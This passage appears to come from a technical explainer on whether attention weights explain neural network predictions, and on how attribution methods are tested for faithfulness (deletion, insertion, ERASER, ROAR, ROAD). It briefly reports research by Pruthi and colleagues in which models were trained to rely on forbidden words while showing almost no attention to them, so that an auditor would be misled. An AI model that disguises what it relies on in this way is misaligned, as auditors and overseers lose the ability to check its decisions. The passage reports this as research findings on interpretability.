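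Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention is explanatory in tasks that involve two texts or translation, where it is essential. In one such task, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training with equal attention weights reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among the three classes would achieve. The network's design makes this drop almost inevitable, because the last layer receives only an average over the first sentence, and the second sentence can influence that average only through the attention weights. When the weights are equal, no information about the second sentence reaches the last layer.

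In question answering with an LSTM, attention and gradients order the words differently. Jain and Wallace measured correlations between the two of 0.17 to 0.30, lower than for IMDb reviews. When Vashishth and colleagues checked 100 texts per task with shuffled attention weights, the prediction was still correct for 84% of film reviews but for only 24% of question-answering texts. This shows that the network needs its attention weights for question answering, but not that they rank the words by importance.

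Another test by Wiegreffe and Pinter provides the strongest evidence that learned weights are not arbitrary. They built a simple network that processes each word separately and fixed its attention weights in advance. If the LSTM's weights are higher for more informative words, they should help this network too.

| Source of the simple network's weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
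| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained rival | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights gave the simple network better F1 scores on all four datasets than the weights it learned by itself. The rival's weights were usually much worse, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than equal weights. The LSTM's attention therefore contains information about which words are useful for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a second network, and a word can be informative even if the LSTM didn't rely on it. The weights might also pass on some information about the right answer, because the LSTM had processed the whole text before computing them.

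### Why not use an attribution method?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would choose attention to explain a prediction. Researchers who present attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction, and their intended user is usually a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Gradient methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and word removal were designed to identify these words. These methods usually take into account the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step of it.

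In the toy example, the gradient through the whole network correctly assigns no importance to "film", which had an attention weight of 0.7. Convenience is a weak argument for attention as well, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

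Bastings and Filippova's argument is persuasive for the goal and user they specify, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are faithful. They don't endorse any particular alternative, and they note that some saliency methods have proved unreliable and that one number per word can explain a deep network only in a very narrow sense. They also accept that attention can be useful for other goals. In one experiment they cite, people finished a task faster with highlights from an attention layer trained with extra supervision.

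Bastings and Filippova also report two results on how training affects attention weights. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep the hidden states of different words distinct, and found that removing highly attended states then changed decisions more easily. This supports the view that the encoder's mixing of information across words is a large part of the problem. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain forbidden words while still relying on them. If those words revealed a protected characteristic, an auditor who checked the model's attention would find almost no weight on them.

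### An explanation or the explanation

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, say this dispute has lasted so long because there are no established criteria for evaluating explanations. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. Part of the disagreement, however, is about what an attention heatmap is meant to show.

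The experiments of 2019 refute, as a general rule for recurrent classifiers, the claim that the words highlighted in an attention heatmap were responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also write that the alternatives they trained should give pause to anyone who hopes to find one true, faithful interpretation in the weights. But they do show that the weights follow a learned pattern that is useful for the task, and that alternatives found for one text at a time make attention look more arbitrary than it is.

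Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second heatmap for the same prediction doesn't make the first one false. This is reasonable if a text contains several pieces of evidence that are each sufficient, but much less so for the network that stored −2 in every hidden state, where all heatmaps are equally compatible with the output and none gives any information about the reasons for it. They also point out that some definitions require an explanation only to be plausible. Under such a definition, other heatmaps are no objection, but then only human judges can evaluate attention, and their approval is not evidence of faithfulness.

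*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on the same defence for a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It also checks how the predictions change when the most attended sentences are removed. *CVTA* (2026) introduces a forecasting model for irregular time series and tests its attention weights with Serrano and Smith's erasure method. On one dataset, masking the three most attended variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while masking the least attended ones had almost no effect. The paper counts this as evidence that the weights are faithful.

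Such a check can show that heavily weighted variables matter more than lightly weighted ones. In a similar test by Serrano and Smith, removing the item with the most attention usually affected a classifier more than removing a random one. But attention weights were worse than gradients at finding the smallest set of items that the decision depended on.

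## Do attention weights explain more in a transformer?

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which had already mixed information between words. A transformer has no recurrent network, and only attention moves information from one word to another. Its weights are still hard to interpret as a record of which words affected which, because there are many sets of them and, after the first layer, the positions they refer to no longer stand for single words.

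### Positions are not words

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. An attention head computes an update for position i as a weighted sum over the positions j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the current vector at position j, and f is a learned linear transformation. The head computes the weights αᵢⱼ by comparing a "query" computed from position i with a "key" computed from each position j. Several heads do this in parallel. A skip connection then adds the old vector to the result, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and the next layer starts from the new vectors.

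BERT-base, a standard text encoder, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for each text. Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, has 16,128 heads. A common way to get one heatmap is to average the last layer's heads at the position the classifier uses for its prediction. This average gives every head equal weight, regardless of how much it affected the outcome. It also leaves out the skip connections, which carry information forward without any attention weight.

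By the last layer, the vector at the position of "film" may contain mostly information from "not" and "good". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to measure this mixing and found a lot of it, although the positions kept some information about their original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer, so a heatmap from the last layer would have shown very little.

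### One head on "not good film"

A hypothetical model with a single attention head gives "not good film" a score of −2, the same as the toy classifier. A position's value contribution is what that position would add to the score, after the output layer, if it received all the attention.

| Position | Attention weight | Value contribution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0.2 | −9 | −1.8 |
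| good | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | −2.0 |

A heatmap of the attention weights would highlight "film", which contributes nothing to the score. The position of "not" contributes 90% of the score but receives less than a third as much attention as "film".

"Film" adds nothing to the sum, but its weight of 0.7 reduces the contributions of the other two words, because the weights must add up to 1. If "film" were deleted and nothing else changed, the weights of "not" and "good" would grow to 2/3 and 1/3, and the score would fall to −6.67. The head therefore matches the toy classifier only on the full text.

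The products also describe positions, which can hold information about other words. In a deeper network, an earlier layer could have copied information about "good" into the position of "not", which might be why the value there is as low as −9. Part of the −1.8 would then come from "good".

As in the recurrent classifiers, other weights would give the same score. With 7/9 on "film", 2/9 on "not" and none on "good", it would still be −2. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves more generally that when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. The paper proposes "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output.

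### What the gradient and LIME include

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau worked out what the gradient and LIME compute for a transformer with one layer and any number of heads. With one head, let cₜ be the value contribution of position t and f the score. The gradient with respect to the word vector at position t is

αₜ Wᵥᵀ W_ℓᵀ + (αₜ / √d) (cₜ − f) Wₖᵀ q

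where Wᵥ, Wₖ and W_ℓ are the value, key and output weights, q is the query of the reading position, and d is the length of the key vectors. The first term is attention multiplied by the value and output weights. The second term describes how a change to the word would change the attention weights themselves. In the example, αₜ(cₜ − f) is +1.4 for "film", −1.4 for "not" and 0 for "good". More attention to "film" would raise the score by taking weight away from "not", which is the dilution effect again.

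For LIME, the coefficient of a word at position t approaches

(3/2) (αₜ cₜ − α′ₜ c′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and c′ₜ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. This is the word's product from the table minus the placeholder's product. LIME therefore gives a word almost nothing if the placeholder would have contributed the same, so the choice of placeholder matters.

Both formulas contain attention multiplied by the value and output weights, but otherwise differ. Raw attention is only the factor αₜ. It is never negative, and because it omits the output layer, it can't show when a later step cancels a word's contribution. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues show, the average and the maximum of the attention weights both ranked "popular" highest, while the gradient methods and LIME did not. Every method gave "questionable" a large value, but only LIME and gradient times input showed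 that it counted against the film.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods give more valuable insights than attention weights. Their formulas show exactly what the weights leave out, but only for a one-layer model without skip connections or feed-forward layers. In a model with more layers, each position could already contain information from other positions before the second layer. They expect approximation errors to accumulate in deeper networks. The LIME formula also assumes a long text of distinct words, although it fitted LIME's output well on reviews that repeated words. A further assumption is that the unnormalised attention scores stay within fixed bounds, so no position in a long text can hold a large share of the attention. Large language models regularly violate that condition.

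### Attention sinks

In many heads, most of the attention goes to one token that carries little meaning, often the first in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the marker that the software puts at the start of every text.

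| Model | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

A head's weights must add up to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. The head can still leave a token's vector nearly unchanged by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, because the skip connection carries the old vector forward. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the model Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. "Film" plays the same role in the one-head example, where it has a large weight and a value of zero.

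Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each round of averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and a deep network has many rounds. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network without the start marker. Small models they trained on 128-token texts formed practically no sinks, while models trained on longer texts formed strong ones. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) goes further and claims that softmax attention needs sinks for at least some tasks that depend on a trigger.

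In models trained without a fixed start marker, the attention sink formed on whichever token came first. A heatmap can therefore highlight the opening word of a review because of its position rather than its meaning.

Deleting the sink does not solve the problem, and it also shows that deletion tests need care. For a model trained with a fixed start marker, removing the marker reduced the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05% but raised the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. A leave-one-out test would rate the marker as extremely important. In a sense it is, but it carries no information about the content of the text.

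Vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens, have a similar problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found unusually large vectors at some patches, mainly in uninformative background areas, and concluded that the network was reusing these patches for internal calculations. An attention map can then highlight a patch of empty sky. They retrained networks with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, which took over this function and made the attention maps smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) connects the large vectors to the sinks in language models. It removes them from trained networks by editing the activations of the neurons that create them, which cleans up the attention maps without retraining.

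### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, tries to convert weights on positions into weights on words. It averages the heads in each layer and adds the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection:

A = 0.5 W_att + 0.5 I

It then multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. Each entry of the product adds up all the paths from a word to a final position.

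Suppose the one-head example has an earlier layer. After that layer, the position of "film" is made up of 0.5 "film", 0.3 "not" and 0.2 "good", the position of "not" is half "not" and half "good", and the position of "good" is unchanged. Rollout gives "film" a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, "not" 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.31, and "good" 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.34. The skip connection at the reading position would shrink all three equally. Half of the weight on "film" has moved to the words mixed into its position, but "film" still comes first because rollout doesn't use the values.

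A second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from each word to the final position. Abnar and Zuidema compared both methods and raw last-layer attention against two reference measures, the gradient and the change in the output when a placeholder replaced a word. The numbers are rank correlations with these measures.

| Method | Verb task, word replaced | Verb task, gradient | Film reviews, gradient |
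|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, tracing the weights back to the words helped a great deal. On film reviews, with a small version of BERT and only 100 texts, all three methods barely correlated with the gradient. A verb's number usually depends on one noun, so the verb task may be easier to explain with a list of highlighted words. The gradient is not a ground truth either, but a correlation of 0.14 gives little reason to rely on rollout for sentiment.

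Rollout also gives the same map whichever class the user asks about. In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which biases rollout towards the start of the text, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and compared it with the paper's own method, which changes the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's method.

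Results for images depend on the dataset. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removed the patches that each method ranked highest and measured how much of a small vision transformer's confidence remained, so lower scores are better. Rollout scored 0.221, while Grad-CAM scored 0.492, slightly worse than a random ranking at 0.480. On MVTec, a dataset of product defect images, the order reversed, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image, did better than rollout.

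### Including the values

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the whole vector that a position adds, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of αᵢⱼ alone. In the one-head example, this gives 1.8 for "not", 0.2 for "good" and 0 for "film". The words are now in the right order, but the signs of their contributions are still missing because a length can't be negative.

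Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had reported that BERT gives very large attention weights to punctuation and to the markers that separate passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little, because the network gave them short vectors. The rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for the separator marker and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Attention heatmaps are therefore most misleading for such tokens. BERT also gave shorter vectors to common words, which the attention weights hardly reflected.

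This measure describes one layer at a time and does not trace a position back to the input words that contributed to it. Kobayashi and colleagues also used it to match German words with their English translations, and the matches were cleaner than those from attention weights. This is some evidence that the lengths are meaningful, but the test compares them with human judgements about translation, so it can't establish what the network used.

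Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the slope of the class score with respect to that weight, which takes the values and the signs into account. In the example, the slopes are the value contributions 0, −9 and −2, so the products are 0, −1.8 and −0.2. For a deep network, the user combines the weighted maps by rollout. Newer variants differ mostly in how they treat the heads. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight each head of a vision transformer, while *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) restricts the calculation to heads it identifies as important. Both still depend on the gradient at a single point, which can be small where the output has saturated.

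### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation conserves the total score at each layer, which attention weights do not do, as Sarpong and Commey point out. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers were incomplete because they applied the propagation rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks.

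The product of an attention weight and a value is the difficult part, since both depend on the input. One version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values, which again yields 0, −1.8 and −0.2 in the one-head example. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance back through the weights to the vectors that determined them. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of AttnLRP as gradient times input with altered rules at the attention and normalisation layers, which needs only one backward pass.

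*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared several methods on three models of gene activity in cells. The test hid genes in the order each method ranked them, and higher scores mean greater faithfulness.

| Method | Model based on Pythia | Model based on Gemma 2 | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
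| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

The paper used the same test to choose the propagation rules for each model, which favours relevance propagation somewhat. But this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and rollout scored almost zero on two of the models.

It is less clear whether AttnLRP improves on CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues called CP-LRP unfaithful because it ignores the path through the weights, and they reported better results for AttnLRP when they inserted or deleted features. But *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out for BERT on two sets of film reviews. Treating the weights as constants helped in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones. This is surprising, because deleting a word does change the attention weights, as deleting "film" did in the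 example. Evidently, a rule can account for more of the network's calculation and still be worse at predicting the effect of a deletion.

### Learning which heads to read

Rollout fixes in advance how to combine the heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learned the combination from experiments on the model. Their method, AT2, is for language models that generate text. It scores each source s, which can be a token or a sentence in the prompt, by

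score(s) = Σ θ_ℓh · Attn_ℓh(s)

where Attn_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the source while the model generates its answer, and θ_ℓh is one coefficient per head. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples, blocked a random half or so of the sources 32 times for each example, and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. The same coefficients apply to every new text.

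AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model, with 400 examples from each dataset. The tests measured how far the probability of the answer fell when the five highest-scoring sources were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than averaging attention over all heads and better than a gradient baseline. It did about as well as a linear surrogate, similar to LIME, fitted separately to each example using many removals. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging the heads did badly.

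In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a football game by listing the distances of three field goals. AT2 highlighted text related to those goals, while averaging the attention heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Training AT2 takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but afterwards each explanation takes less than half as long as a single run.

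Attention weights therefore contain a good deal of information about which parts of a prompt an answer depends on. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, each with one fixed coefficient, and these coefficients could not predict the effect of removing parts of unfamiliar texts if the attention weights were unrelated to that effect. The coefficients also worked about as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned them on a general dataset instead of the task in question. So averaged attention failed on Phi-3.5-mini largely because of the averaging.

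However, the attention weights alone don't show which heads to trust. AT2 learned that from tens of thousands of interventions, so it is a post-hoc surrogate that uses attention as its input rather than an explanation taken directly from the model. Its success also depends on having many heads. In the one-head example, it could only multiply 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 by the same coefficient, which would never rank "not" first.

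"Faithful" here means accurate about the effects of blocking sources. AT2 was both trained and tested on those effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights capture only the first-order effects of removing a source and miss interactions between tokens. AT2 predicts the effect of removing two words by adding their scores, so, like SLALOM, it could not represent the toy classifier.

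## How can faithfulness be tested when the true reasons are unknown?

Most tests of faithfulness on real networks, like those of AT2, remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. These tests don't require knowing the network's true reasons, because removing a feature should change the output if the output depended on it.

### Deletion and insertion curves

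Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two faithfulness tests for explanations of image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels in steps, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the resulting curve is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

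Researchers have often compared heatmaps with boxes that people drew around the objects, but this comparison can count a correct heatmap as wrong. For example, a network may recognise a car by the road underneath it. A heatmap that highlights the road is then correct, even though it doesn't match the box around the car.

Pixels removed from an image must be replaced with something. If the insertion test added pixels to a plain grey canvas, the classifier might label an oval patch a balloon, whatever the patch contained. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can usually compensate for small blurred regions using their surroundings. The insertion and deletion scores therefore depend on the choice of replacement as well as on the explanation.

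### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual measures for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Let r be the words an explanation selects, x∖r the text without them, and m(x)ⱼ the probability the model gives to its predicted class j. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is the loss when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency is the loss when only those words are kept. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If an explanation scores every word instead of selecting a few, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words in turn and average the results.

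In the running example, "not good film" has a score f of −2. Taking −f as the score of the negative class gives 2 for the full text. Suppose an explanation has to select two words:

| Selected pair | Score without the pair | Comprehensiveness | Score with only the pair | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| not, film | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| good, film | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

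Comprehensiveness is highest for "not" and "film", although the model never uses "film". Removing "not" turns the review into praise, which lowers the negative score from 2 to −2, and removing "film" as well leaves it at −2. Removing "not" and "good" lowers the score only to 0, because no praise remains. Sufficiency correctly ranks "not" and "good" first, since they reproduce the full score by themselves. Converting the scores to probabilities, as the formulas require, doesn't change either ranking.

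Deletion and insertion curves differ in the same way. Removing the words in the order "not", "film", "good" gives scores of 2, −2, −2 and 0, and no other order has a smaller area under the curve. For insertion, the best order is "not", "good", "film", which gives 0, 0, 2 and 2.

Sufficiency fails in other cases. A review might contain both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", either of which is enough for a confident negative prediction. An explanation that lists only one of them gets a perfect sufficiency score even if the network used both. Comprehensiveness reveals the omission, because removing the listed word hardly changes the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues report both measures and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

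### Damaged input or lost evidence?

A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that accuracy may then drop because the damage is unfamiliar, not because information was lost. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Lost information can therefore account for only about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost.

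Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument too weak. They say that replacing the features clearly caused the drop in the given trained network, and that a network already familiar with the damaged input would be a different network. They object instead that training never taught the network how to respond to such inputs, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and the settings its designers chose.

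They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, a removal method replaces the word with the mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in that training. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for an input containing only the mask token. No training example determined that output, so the explanation can reflect the random numbers the network started with, while people expect it to show what the network learned from its data.

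The choice of replacement also matters for text. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. Replacing words with the mask token or hiding them from the attention layers lowered accuracy the least. On single sentences from film reviews, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did.

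This may help to explain a result from El Kacemi and colleagues. They trained a legal model with a penalty against stereotyping, and the sufficiency scores of its SHAP explanations got worse. The scores also got worse when the penalty used shuffled word pairs unrelated to stereotypes. Sufficiency depends on the model's output for a few isolated words, so either penalty could have changed how the model responds to fragments without making SHAP less accurate about whole judgments.

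### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. It computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking was good, the new network should be much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues repeated this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels replaced, and trained five networks at each level.

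The first test of the method used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy still fell quickly if the model was not retrained, which made this ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

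The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent, after the top-ranked 90% of pixels were removed. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| Ranking used for removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
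| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Like SmoothGrad, the last two methods in the table compute gradients for noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients and VarGrad takes their variance.

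The popular methods failed partly because their values were ranked with the sign included. Ranking from highest to lowest puts pixels that count strongly against the class at the bottom, so they stay in the image and the new network can learn from them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. But squaring alone explains only a small part of the gap to the two best methods.

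Neighbouring pixels usually carry similar information, so removing scattered pixels destroys less of it than removing a solid patch. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely across the image. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed that this spread affects the ROAR score. They altered finished maps without using the network or the data, for example by blurring them. Such processing can't add information about the network, but it often improved the score. On three image datasets, blurrier maps were consistently associated with better scores.

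*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar case. Its own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth. After smoothing, InputIBA's maps did about as well as Grad-CAM's. A good ROAR score may therefore partly reflect how smooth a map is.

### Is the retrained network the right one to test?

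ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the inputs may have been uninformative, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image.

The second possibility can hide which features the original network used. In the background texts from the section on SHAP, "film" occurs exactly when "not" does, and the toy classifier uses "not" and ignores "film". If we delete "not" from every text and retrain, the new model can use "film" instead and make the same predictions. Because accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR gives a correct explanation no credit for ranking "not" first. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more features until accuracy falls sharply. That would show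 that "not" and "film" together matter, but not which of them the original model used.

Hase and colleagues add that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations together. A loan applicant can't use it to check whether the explanation of one particular decision is faithful.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a bird as important, for example, removing them leaves a grey silhouette. The retrained network may recognise the bird from its silhouette and stay accurate, which would make a good explanation look bad.

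Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that such leaks through the shape of the removed area strongly affect the results of pixel-removal tests. Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the outline of each gap harder to see by filling it with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. ROAD is also meant to work without retraining, so it can test the original network and uses up to 99% less computation. Rong and colleagues report that different removal tests agree more closely when gaps are filled this way. But Song and colleagues found the association between blurry maps and good scores in ROAD as well, so the better agreement may partly reflect a bias the tests share.

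### Networks trained to accept gaps

Another solution is to include inputs with missing features in the model's training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text, with the same label but between 50 and 95% of its words hidden. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with hidden words was up to 22.9 points higher than with ordinary training, and the method of removing words no longer made much difference.

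The training also lowered explanation scores on a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the set with the highest comprehensiveness, which averaged 55.8 points for ordinary networks and 31.6 for those trained on gaps. They conclude that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs, because it's easier to find a fragment that pushes the network's confidence close to 0 or 1. They would therefore use the specially trained network despite its lower scores.

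*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies training for hidden words to masked language models, the family that includes BERT. Madsen and colleagues see designing models whose explanations are easy to test as a possible new direction for the field, separate from post-hoc and intrinsic explanation. Such a model only has to give meaningful outputs when words are missing, so it doesn't have to be simple enough to read.

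However, this training can change which words a network uses. Since the fragments keep the label of the complete text, the fragment "good" from "not good film" has the label "negative". Over many texts, the network learns to predict the typical label of the texts a fragment could have come from. This prediction is the conditional value function from the section on SHAP. If "film" always occurs with "not", the network should learn to use "film" whenever "not" is hidden. A removal test would then correctly show that "film" matters to this network, but the word might not matter to a network trained normally.

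The approach also requires control over training, so an auditor can't use it on a finished network. Hase and colleagues point out that training a separate network just for the evaluation would bring back the problem with ROAR, because the explanations might be faithful to one network and not to the other.

### Explanations made for the test

Some explanation methods are computed from the same kind of measurement later used to evaluate them. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their two tests, covers an image with thousands of random masks. A pixel's value is the average probability of the class over the masked images in which the pixel is visible. On ResNet-50, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both tests, with a deletion score of 0.108 compared with 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.727 compared with 0.677. RISE may be more faithful, but it also has an advantage because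 it is computed from the network's responses to partly hidden images.

Hase and colleagues searched directly for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness score. Their method starts with a random set, swaps some of the words for others, and keeps the change if the score improves. It runs ten such searches in parallel. With each method limited to about 1,000 runs of the network, this was the only one that consistently beat picking sets at random and keeping the best. Random picking had better sufficiency scores than LIME in nine of ten comparisons.

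They argue that optimising the scores directly is appropriate once the network has been trained on gaps. This is reasonable when the score measures exactly what the user wants to know, such as which few words are enough to keep the prediction. But a high score is then not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful in any broader sense. In the toy example, a search for the two words with the highest comprehensiveness returns "not" and "film", and a longer search would return the same pair.

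### Do the tests agree with one another?

Deletion and insertion often favour different methods. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that mark a few regions sharply, because the probability then falls quickly, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, because they also add useful secondary information to the empty image. The paper's own method did best on deletion, and RISE did best on insertion.

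*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found an even clearer reversal on 100 ImageNet pictures. RISE had the best insertion score at 0.50, compared with 0.28 for LRP and DeepLIFT. On deletion, where lower is better, LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.014, Integrated Gradients 0.029 and RISE 0.044. Scores varied a lot from picture to picture, but the two tests would lead a reader to recommend different methods.

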